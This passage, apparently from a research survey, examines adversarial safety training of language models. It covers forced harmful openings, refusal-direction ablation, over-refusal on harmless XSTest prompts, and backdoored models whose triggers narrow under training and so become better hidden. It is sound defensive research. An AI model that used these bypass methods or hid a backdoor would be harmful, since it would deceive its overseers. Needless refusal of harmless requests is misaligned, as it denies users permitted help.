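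The researchers paired 26 harmful requests with four kinds of candidate response: the refusals each model wrote most often on XSTest, the refusals the other models wrote most often, 24 generic refusals not written for any particular request, and harmful answers from the undefended models.

| Change from the undefended model, in nats per token | Own refusal | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
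|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen, self-distillation | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama, self-distillation | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |

The DAT-trained Qwen model's usual refusal is "Sorry, I can't do that." DAT made each token of it about 56 times as likely on average, and each token of a generic refusal about $10^{20}$ times less likely. This is what training on one string would produce. Self-distillation made every kind of refusal more likely. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only one or two usual refusals per model, and the researchers trained each model once.

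Even so, DAT lowered the probability of harmful answers much more than that of generic refusals, so generic refusals became more likely relative to harmful answers. The DAT model may have learned a broader distinction between refusing and complying, along with an extreme preference for one refusal sentence.

The wording of a model's refusals is also weak evidence of which requests it refuses. A model that always refuses in the same words may still judge each request carefully. Among the models trained without harmless prompts, self-distillation raised the model's own, other and generic refusals by 0.33, 0.40 and 0.22 nats. This is the pattern expected of a model that learned to refuse in general, but the model answered none of the 250 harmless questions. In the control model with set refusals, training raised only the model's own wording, by 0.70 nats, and the model refused almost as indiscriminately.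 The wording test can therefore show how narrowly training changed the output, but not whether the model learned what its overseers object to.

### Forced openings

Ordinary safety training often produces refusals that depend on their first few words, which should make them fragile. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base model, which had received no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. An opening apology is usually followed by a refusal, so training can make a model look safe just by changing how its answers begin.

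Qi and colleagues found that the chat model's next-token probabilities along harmful answers differed most from the base model's over the first few tokens. When the researchers forced the chat model to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful help in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

They also explain why reinforcement learning might leave this weakness in place. It rewards or penalises answers that the model writes itself, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal has few chances to learn what to do after a complying opening.

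To fix this, they put such openings into the training data. They used 256 harmful requests, and in half of the training examples the refusal began after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The attack with forty forced tokens then succeeded in 4.5% of cases. The success rate of GCG, which the training did not include, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same harmful instructions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a related effect of training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the average suppression of unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the model became better at resisting forced openings.

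Akhondzadeh and colleagues applied this test to adversarially trained models. They collected 59 harmful answers from the undefended Qwen model to 30 requests, and forced each model to continue from the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens of these answers. The models saw the plain request, so the forced opening was the only attack. The researchers sampled eight continuations each time and sorted them into harmful compliance, explicit refusal, deflection (coherent text that neither helps nor openly refuses) and broken text.

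Without a forced opening, both trained Qwen models almost always refused. By the time the forced opening was eight tokens long, the DAT model no longer refused directly. It mostly produced broken text, such as a stray word repeated, and complied in a minority of cases. The self-distilled model kept a substantial share of its refusals and did better than DAT at every length, though the gap narrowed as the openings grew longer. In one continuation, it followed an offer of code for secretly tracking people with "Just kidding" and an explanation that this is illegal.

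On Llama, this advantage disappeared. After eight forced tokens, both models complied 9% of the time, but DAT explicitly refused in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for the self-distilled model. DAT again produced a lot of broken text. Self-distillation therefore doesn't reliably teach a model to return to an explicit refusal, even though this was one of its main purposes.

The low rate of compliance after DAT suggests that the training suppressed harmful text well beyond the opening, unlike the safety training that Qi and colleagues studied. But the broken text suggests that DAT put nothing coherent in its place. Akhondzadeh and colleagues had predicted this gap from DAT's objective.

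The wording result suggests another possible reason. DAT made one sentence extremely likely and other refusals extremely unlikely, and that sentence fits badly into the middle of an email or a block of code. In one Llama continuation, the model wrote meaningless programming jargon and then "Sorry, I can't do that." The model may have had some tendency to refuse but no natural way to express it at that point. If so, failing to turn back isn't good evidence that it didn't recognise the request as harmful.

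*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a model gets deeper into a harmful answer, its internal activations distinguish harmful from harmless content more clearly, but mainly when an experimenter inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The signal is much weaker in the tokens of the answer itself. A model can therefore contain information about harm that has little influence on the next word it generates.

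The classification of continuations is also imperfect. The researchers identified refusals by searching for fixed phrases and harmful compliance by using a grading program. The program counted one self-distilled answer as compliance even though the answer argued that gambling addicts should never take payday loans.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a harmless question about how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. Of the three accounts, only patchwork heuristics predicts that a model will refuse such questions. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may have become less challenging for the strongest models.

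| Model and training | Behaviours on which any attack succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, undefended | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, DAT then self-distillation | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama, undefended | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama, self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

On Qwen, the model trained with the more robust method also refused more harmless prompts. On Llama, the model trained with self-distillation was much more robust to the tested attacks than the one trained with DAT, and it answered slightly more harmless prompts. Over-refusal therefore doesn't always rise with robustness, although every model in the table that resisted most attacks answered at most half of the harmless prompts.

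The size of the drop depends on how researchers measure it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that DAT reduced Llama's answer rate by 38 percentage points, while Hu and colleagues' own figures show a reduction of about 20 points, from 66.0% to 46.4%. The difference comes mainly from the undefended model, since the two teams' figures for the trained model are fairly close.

The models also refused in different ways. The DAT-trained Qwen model gave 112 flat refusals and 11 indirect ones, while the self-distilled model gave one flat refusal and 169 indirect ones, some of which included help. For example, its reply to a question about how to terminate a Python process described the request as inappropriate and then gave the commands. This is a fault, but a less serious one than withholding the answer.

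The categories show more about what triggers the refusals. Each row covers 25 harmless prompts and gives the share that the Qwen model refused.

| Category | Undefended | DAT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless contexts, such as games and fiction | 12% | 88% | 92% |
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Nonsensical group, real discrimination | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 72% | 88% | 84% |
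| Harmless targets | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| Homonyms | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Real group, nonsensical discrimination | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Privacy of public figures | 8% | 8% | 16% |

Refusals of harmless requests containing homonyms, such as "kill" in the example above, rose from 8% to 68% under self-distillation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say the pattern suggests sensitivity to surface cues, but warn that such errors "do not by themselves identify the learned mechanism".

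The training seems to have made the model cautious about particular subjects or words rather than more cautious in general. A general increase in caution should have raised refusals by similar amounts in categories that started at similar levels, but refusals of definitions rose from 0% to 92%, while refusals of questions about public figures' privacy rose only from 8% to 16%. With 25 prompts in each category, this difference is far too large to be chance. It fits the patchwork account better, although a model with one general idea of harm might also have become much more cautious about violence than about privacy if violent requests dominated its training.

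The DAT-trained Qwen model refused 88% of the prompts about games and fiction. CHASE linked similar refusals to the fictional framings in its attacks, but Qwen's training prompts came from a diffusion model that followed no attacker's strategy. The violent words in the game and fiction prompts may matter as much as the fictional setting.

### Where needless refusals come from

Training can teach a model to associate refusal with every part of a harmful request, including the harmless parts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harm from training requests and leaving the rest. For example, they turned a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents into one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They used ordinary safety fine-tuning, without rounds of adversarial attack.

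A Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After Xue and colleagues trained it on harmful requests alone, it refused 100%. When they gave most of the training weight to ordinary harmless examples from the Alpaca collection, it still refused 71%. They also rewrote the cleaned-up requests to be less and less like the originals, and this second model's refusal rate fell to 45% for the least similar version. The model refused more often when requests resembled those in its training, even though none of the rewritten requests asked for anything harmful.

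Qi and colleagues' training with forced openings had the same problem, in that a model could learn to back out of a complying opening without learning when it should. In their own test, ordinary usefulness fell only slightly, as the model's win rate against a reference model went from 51.8% to 49.5%. Xue and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 2, with Alpaca as the harmless data. The success rate of forced openings on one set of harmful instructions fell from 62% to 3%, but the model refused 51% of grade-school maths problems, up from 0.2%.

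Harmless examples work better when they resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 cleaned-up requests paired with helpful answers. For Llama 3, refusals dropped from 96% to 1% on maths problems and from 57% to 21% on Koala, a set of everyday requests. The Koala figure is still above the 5% measured before training, although they claim that their method brings refusals below the level before training. The success rate of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety test, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 85.7% before any training.

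*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same idea to role-play and hypothetical framings, which can disguise harmful requests. Its training data pair harmless requests in these framings with real answers, so that the framing alone no longer predicts a refusal.

Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones doesn't always stop a model from refusing harmless requests. Half of the harmless prompts that Akhondzadeh and colleagues used for Llama were lookalikes of this kind, taken from two collections other than XSTest. The share of XSTest prompts that the model answered still fell from 80.0% to 73.2% after one round, 60.0% after three and 44.0% after seven. The method may contribute to this decline, because training on harmless prompts keeps the model close to its state at the start of each round. If it has already begun to refuse a harmless question by then,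 the training preserves the refusal.

The released Llama model with circuit breakers answered 79.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, almost as many as the undefended model, though it remained easy to break. However, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that the training data for the released circuit-breaker models included XSTest. When retrained without XSTest, the Llama model answered slightly fewer of the prompts and a Mistral model answered far fewer. The Mistral model had learned to output gibberish as a defence.

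In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) report more promising results from a method closely related to self-distillation. They also gave the teacher a plain request and the student a disguised one. They trained on 100 harmful requests with ready-made PAIR jailbreaks, then trained a separate attacker against each finished model. The attackers succeeded on about 97% of new behaviours against the undefended models and close to 0% against the trained ones. On one model, gpt-oss-20b, a baseline trained on fixed answers was about as robust, but it refused many more harmless requests and fell to single-digit accuracy on three tests of general ability.

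The harmless-lookalike scores in Han and colleagues' main results come from models trained with the same method to mention relevant safety facts, not from the models that withstood the attacker. Two of the three did at least as well as before training, and the third fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale that runs to 1. So the method needn't cause much over-refusal when it teaches safety facts. To learn whether this is also true when it teaches resistance to jailbreaks, the researchers would have to test the models that withstood the attacker on harmless lookalikes.

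## Measurements inside adversarially trained models

When a model refuses to explain how to kill a computer process, it may have misjudged the request as harmful, or it may have judged the request correctly and refused anyway because of the word "kill". The refusal looks the same in both cases, so some researchers measure the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a prompt. Similar measurements can help show whether adversarial training improves a model's recognition of harm or only makes the model refuse more reliably when it recognizes harm.

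### Estimating a direction and testing it

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, usually thousands, which researchers treat as a point in space. To find a direction associated with harm, they run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the points in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose there were only two numbers, and the harmful requests averaged (4, 3) and the harmless ones (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one:

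$$\hat r=\frac{(4,3)-(1,-1)}{5}=(0.6,\;0.8).$$

A new request at (2, 3) has a score of $0.6\times2+0.8\times3=3.6$ along this direction. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2, so the new request looks more like the harmful ones.

So far this is only a correlation. If the harmful requests were all commands and the harmless ones all questions, the same subtraction would produce a direction for commands. Even a direction that tracks harm might have no effect on the answer. In a causal test, the experimenter changes only the activation's score and checks whether the behaviour changes. Setting the new request's score to zero moves its activation from (2, 3) to (−0.16, 0.12). If the model then stops refusing, and an equally large change in a random direction has no effect, the original direction matters for refusal.

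Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this test to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They estimated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then chose the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reproduced the removal result with the necessary control. Removing the estimated direction cut refusal rates from at least 92% to at most 6%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

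A single direction that controls all refusals could be the one feature for "objectionable" that general intent predicts, or a shared signal triggered by many local rules. It might carry the judgement that a request is harmful, or only the decision to refuse. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction to one model, the model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga was "potentially harmful". Adding the direction may have changed the model's judgement of yoga, or the phrase may just be how the model words its refusals.

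Later work also suggests that the single direction is less fundamental than it seemed. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that the directions share a core of refusal features, while other features affect only the style of the refusal.

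### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two positions in the prompt in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the last of the formatting tokens that end the prompt. Zhao and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

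Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show whether the two directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to influence whether the model classifies a request as harmful, while the refusal direction seems mainly to influence the kind of reply it gives.

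In this test, the refusal direction may itself push the model towards saying "No", which could hide a smaller effect on the judgement of harm. The low cosine is also weak evidence of separation. *RefusalGuard* (2026) points out that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its own analysis found a similarly low cosine, largely because the test data contained many needless refusals.

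Zhao and colleagues also used the activations to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage that this method classified correctly.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| Harmful requests the model answered | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Persuasion prompts that got a harmful answer | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

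The activations usually placed the needlessly refused requests with the harmless ones, so most of these refusals were not failures to recognise that a request was harmless. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, the measure classified as harmless more than 40% of the plain harmful requests that the models answered. On Llama 2, it classified most of the successful persuasion prompts as harmless. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to work by making the model judge a harmful request to be harmless, and others by preventing a judgement of harm from leading to refusal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's cut-off between harmful and harmless may not be the best one, so it could have misclassified some of these requests.

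*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) warns that researchers need a measure of recognition that doesn't depend on refusal before they claim that a model knows a request is harmful but answers anyway. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm is one such measure, though it also relies on the model's own answer.

### How a model can recognise harm and still follow a heuristic

A network can represent harm accurately but give it little weight. In an invented example, $h$ is 1 if a request is harmful, and $s$ is 1 if it contains alarming words. Two models both represent $h$ perfectly, and each refuses when its weighted total of $h$ and $s$ exceeds 1.

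| Request | $h$ | $s$ | Model A: $2h$ | Model B: $0.5h+1.5s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 1 | 1 | 2, refuses | 2, refuses |
| Ordinary harmless | 0 | 0 | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Harmful, in mild words | 1 | 0 | 2, refuses | 0.5, answers (wrong) |
| Harmless, with an alarming word | 0 | 1 | 0, answers | 1.5, refuses (wrong) |

If training contains only the first two kinds of request, it doesn't favour model A over model B, because once model B handles them correctly, further training would change its weights little. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests how real models might end up like B. Safety training data often begin every refusal with the same stock sentence, and the repetition may lead models to associate that sentence with superficial features of harmful prompts.

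Suppose that adversarial training adds the third kind of request. Model B can fix the failure by raising the weight on $h$ from 0.5 to 1.2. It then refuses the mildly worded harmful request but still needlessly refuses the harmless one with an alarming word. Attacks succeed less often even though the model's recognition of harm hasn't changed. Training would also need harmless lookalikes to lower the weight on $s$.

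Real models respond to both harm and alarming wording when refusing requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* varied the two independently, with 120 requests in each of four groups. A small Qwen model refused every harmful request, even those without alarming words. It also refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming words, compared with 8% of harmless requests without them. Harm therefore had the larger effect on refusal.

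### Latent adversarial training

Some evidence suggests that training against perturbations removes shortcuts. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) trained toy networks on artificial data in which some features survived small perturbations and others didn't. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the features that didn't survive. The general-intent account relies on this process, but a feature that doesn't matter to the overseers, such as an alarming word or a fictional setting, could easily survive a small perturbation.

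In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the language model Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one given latent adversarial training at the fourth layer. They calculated the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then used singular value decomposition to split these differences into perpendicular components and find the share of the variation that each explains. If all the differences pointed the same way, the first component would explain 100%.

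| Training | First component | Second component | Refusals left after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 17% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made refusal easier to approximate with a single vector, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more dimensions. The direction they estimated from the latent adversarially trained model also had the largest effect on refusal in all three models. However, the first component's share of the difference grew by only about five percentage points, while the second's quadrupled. Together the two components account for more of the difference, but the first is less dominant. This may be why a forum summary of the same study, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT)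 Improves the Representation of Refusal*, calls refusal "more distributed" while the paper calls it more concentrated.

The remaining refusal rates don't clearly distinguish the original model from the latent-trained one, since their 95% intervals overlap (17% to 24% and 14% to 20%). Only the model with perturbed embeddings clearly differs from the other two. The study covers a single model family, and the paired instructions differ in much more than harmfulness. One example pairs a request to write software exploits with a request for health tips, so the components could partly reflect topic or wording.

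These results don't suggest that the model became better at recognising harm. When Abbas and colleagues plotted the activations along their two main axes of variation, harmful and harmless requests overlapped more after latent adversarial training than before. The plot isn't good evidence that recognition got worse, because the requests could still be clearly separated in other dimensions.

The geometry of a network's activations can also change without an equivalent change in how the network computes its answer. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained GPT-2 Small models that were equally good at one language task. The simplicity of their representations and the size of the circuits that performed the task did not always change together.

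Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, studied R2D2, the method that trains against GCG suffixes, in a 7-billion-parameter model. They looked for directions that control refusal without greatly changing answers to safe prompts. According to an online summary of the paper, the best place to control refusal moved from late layers to early ones during training. Refusal may therefore be determined earlier in the network, but an earlier decision can depend on surface features as easily as a later one.

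### Learning to refuse without the usual signal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four quite different kinds of jailbreak moved a model's activations in a similar way, lowering the score along the refusal direction. When they restored the score to its usual value for undisguised harmful requests, jailbreaks that had previously worked mostly failed.

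ReFAT uses this finding to do adversarial training with less compute. It removes the refusal direction during some of the training on harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway, which replaces the search for attack prompts. It re-estimates the direction every four training steps because the direction can move as the model changes. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The middle column gives the rate of harmful answers with the refusal direction removed, and the last gives the share of 100 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

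| Training | Harmful answers without the direction | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Refusals, with no removal | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 97.6% |

The second row is a control because it uses the same data as ReFAT. Training on more refusals made almost no difference, so the improvement came from removing the direction during training. ReFAT also reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites the prompt, from 29.9% to 11.5%. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed similar improvements.

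Yu and colleagues describe the refusal direction as a measure of how harmful a request seems to the model. This would mean that jailbreaks make requests seem harmless and that ReFAT teaches the model to judge harm more robustly. Zhao and colleagues dispute the claim about jailbreaks because, in their measurements, some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model's activations still grouped the request with harmful ones. If they are right, ReFAT may have taught the model to base refusals on information about harm that it already had but had used through only one signal, without improving its ability to recognize harm.

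With the refusal direction removed, a model might also learn to refuse because of topics or phrases that were common in the 5,000 harmful training requests, rather than because a request is harmful. The high XSTest scores are evidence against this, but the training data included the other 150 XSTest prompts, which makes the test easier than an unfamiliar set. Yu and colleagues also show two attacks that still worked, one that drew an answer in Italian and one that drew heavy slang. A model that judged harm in general should have had less trouble with a change of language. They suggest estimating the refusal direction from more varied language.

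The direction may also stop representing refusal after many updates. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), a later method of the same kind, tried re-estimating the direction during training and found the result very unstable, so it used a fixed direction from the original model instead.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, give a reason not to treat this kind of robustness as a sign of better judgement. They trained models on a series of ordinary tasks and mixed in 350 refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones, without any adversarial search. Before training, removing Llama's refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 69%. After training, they estimated the direction again, and removing it reduced those refusals by only 6%. But Llama's rate of refusing difficult harmless requests also rose from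 72% to 84%, and Mistral's rose from 13% to 68%.

Refusal can depend less on one direction while the model gets worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only one layer and 60 prompts, and they caution that a different single direction might still control the refusals.

Their result also contrasts with Yu and colleagues' control, in which training on refusals left Llama almost as dependent on the direction as before. The wording of the refusals may explain part of the difference. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a model with about a billion parameters and linked a narrow refusal direction to training data in which refusals repeatedly open with the same words. More varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions. If this holds generally, the single direction reflects how developers write refusals more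 than how models understand harm. The DAT-trained Qwen model, which used the same sentence for nearly every refusal, should then have an especially narrow refusal signal.

### Training on simulated jailbroken activations

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating recognition from its link to refusal, because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It trains a small additional network that reads the model's activations and pushes them towards refusal when necessary. Training alternates between two steps. The first simulates jailbroken activations by shifting those of ordinary harmful requests, favouring shifts that the small network corrects poorly. The second trains the network to correct the shifted activations while leaving those of harmless requests alone. The training data contains no jailbreak prompts.

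An initial experiment gave Chen and colleagues good reason to avoid real jailbreaks. They trained an existing steering method, AlphaSteer, on Mistral with GCG attacks alone. This lowered the harmfulness score, out of 100, from 75 to 36 under AutoDAN and from 63 to 38 under PAIR. Adding AutoDAN to the training reduced the AutoDAN score to 2 but hardly changed the PAIR score. The patchwork account predicts this, although the GCG training had already given some protection against the other attacks.

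On Llama-3-8B, the new method reduced the average harmfulness score over six kinds of attack from 14.9 to 4.0. It increased needless refusals of borderline requests from 7.4% to 16.6%, compared with 38.4% for latent adversarial training and 49.0% for circuit breakers, which were about as robust. But Chen and colleagues had trained on 500 borderline requests from OR-Bench, and the test requests came from the same collection. On Mistral, attacks adapted to the defence raised the GCG score from 7.1 to as much as 15.5, still far below the undefended model's 63.3.

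To see why simulation helped, Chen and colleagues measured how closely the simulated activations resembled real jailbreaks. For each kind of attack, they found the ten main directions along which real jailbroken activations vary. The coverage of a simulated activation $h$ is the share of its squared length that lies along those directions:

$$\text{coverage}(h)=\frac{\|P h\|^2}{\|h\|^2},$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of $h$ in those ten directions. In a two-dimensional example where real jailbreaks vary only along the first axis, the activation (3, 4) has a coverage of 9/25, or 36%. During training, coverage rose for all six kinds of attack as the harmfulness scores fell. When the researchers simulated only activations that led to one fixed complying opening, coverage stopped rising early for most attacks, and the defence was weaker.

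They present coverage as an aid to interpretation, not as proof of causation. Coverage averages only the 20 simulated activations that best match each attack, so it can be high even if most of the others don't resemble anything an attacker would produce. Better simulation might also improve both coverage and robustness without one causing the other.

Because the original weights stayed fixed, the language model's activations must already have contained enough information to tell many disguised harmful requests from harmless ones, and training only taught the added network to use it. That information might reflect the jailbreak wording rather than the harm. Testing harmless requests in jailbreak wording could distinguish the two, but Chen and colleagues measured needless refusals only on borderline questions.

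Their result shows that a stronger link between recognizing harm and refusing can account for large gains in robustness, but it doesn't establish that other forms of adversarial training work the same way. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT change the language model itself, so they could also improve its recognition of harm. Testing this would require measuring harm recognition and refusal separately in the same model before and after training, using disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. Abbas and colleagues and Yu and colleagues each estimated a single direction from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so their measurements can't distinguish better recognition of harm from a stronger tendency to refuse when the model recognizes it.

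## Training models already known to misbehave

Measuring activations can't show how a model would behave on inputs that nobody has tried. To check some of these inputs, experimenters give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They keep the trigger secret until adversarial training is over, then test the model on it.

Adversarially training a model already known to misbehave is the most direct test of a reachable-distribution proxy, a rule that matches the overseers' wishes on every input the red team can produce. A model that misbehaves only when it meets a trigger already follows such a rule, and the experimenter knows both the misbehaviour and the trigger. In an ordinary model, nobody knows whether such an exception exists, and the input that would reveal it may be as hard to produce as the factors of RSA-2048. The test shows only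 whether training removes an exception, not whether training would create one.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place while the model gets better at recognising the backdoor's trigger. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes this result as better concealment, while *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a stronger backdoor.

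Suppose, for example, that a model is triggered to misbehave by the phrase "blue heron", but detects it imprecisely and also misbehaves on "blue crane". A red team that doesn't know the trigger may find "blue crane" by chance, and developers then train the model to behave well on that phrase. The model can learn this by losing the misbehaviour altogether or by restricting it to the exact phrase "blue heron", and the training loss is the same either way. If the trigger has narrowed, the red team finds no more failures and the model looks repaired.

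### Perturbations in place of the trigger

Latent adversarial training can target a backdoor without knowing its trigger, because the adversary changes the model's activations instead of its input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it to remove backdoors, also called trojans, without any examples that set them off. Their adversary searched for the change to the activations that made the desired answer least likely.

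Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific target. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the network that turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into an answer. For each prompt they have a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$. The adversary finds the perturbation, up to a maximum size $\epsilon$, that most favours the harmful answer:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

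Training then changes $\theta$ to reduce $L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y)$, so that the model gives the harmless answer despite the perturbation.

Suppose a trigger moves one activation from 0 to 3, and the model misbehaves whenever this activation exceeds 2. An adversary that can move the activation by 2.5 will produce the misbehaviour without the trigger, so training can correct it, but an adversary limited to 1.5 will never produce it. The method therefore depends on choosing the right layers and a large enough perturbation, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that both choices mattered in practice.

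The researchers tested the method on five language models that others had backdoored to give harmful help when a prompt contained a trigger. The defender didn't know the triggers and had only a general idea of the behaviour, drawn from a separate collection of harmful text. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The researchers then added latent perturbations at four layers. A separate model, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the results, giving safer answers higher scores. The table shows four of the five models.

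| Trigger | Before, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and perturbations, with trigger | After DPO and perturbations, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, but DPO with perturbations largely removed it. Sheshadri and colleagues found no substantial harm to answers when the prompt lacked the trigger, and general knowledge scores were less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone.

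After training with perturbations, answers to prompts with the trigger still scored between 1.1 and 3.9 points lower than answers to prompts without it, so some of the backdoor may have remained. The table therefore doesn't fully support the researchers' suggestion that the method solves the problem of backdoors that survive safety training. However, an odd string in the prompt might also lower the score of a model that never had a backdoor. The researchers could check this by adding the same strings to prompts for a clean model.

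In another condition, closer to ordinary adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues added a red team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers to the DPO training. Scores rose on two models, from −8.7 to −4.2 and from −1.3 to 0.6, but hardly changed on the other three. Training on a red team's plausible guess at a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor mostly intact.

The success of latent perturbations doesn't show that the models learned general intent. The defender knew roughly what harm to look for, and the adversary searched for activations that would produce it. That search might miss a backdoor with a subtler effect, such as slightly worse advice on one subject. All the models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

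Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that their method would remove the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, not just suppress it, but they say their results don't yet confirm this. Another of their experiments, which tried to make a model forget hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge, suggests that suppression is common. After ordinary forgetting methods, repeated training on only two examples restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance. Adding latent perturbations to those methods reduced the average to 59.9%.

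### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

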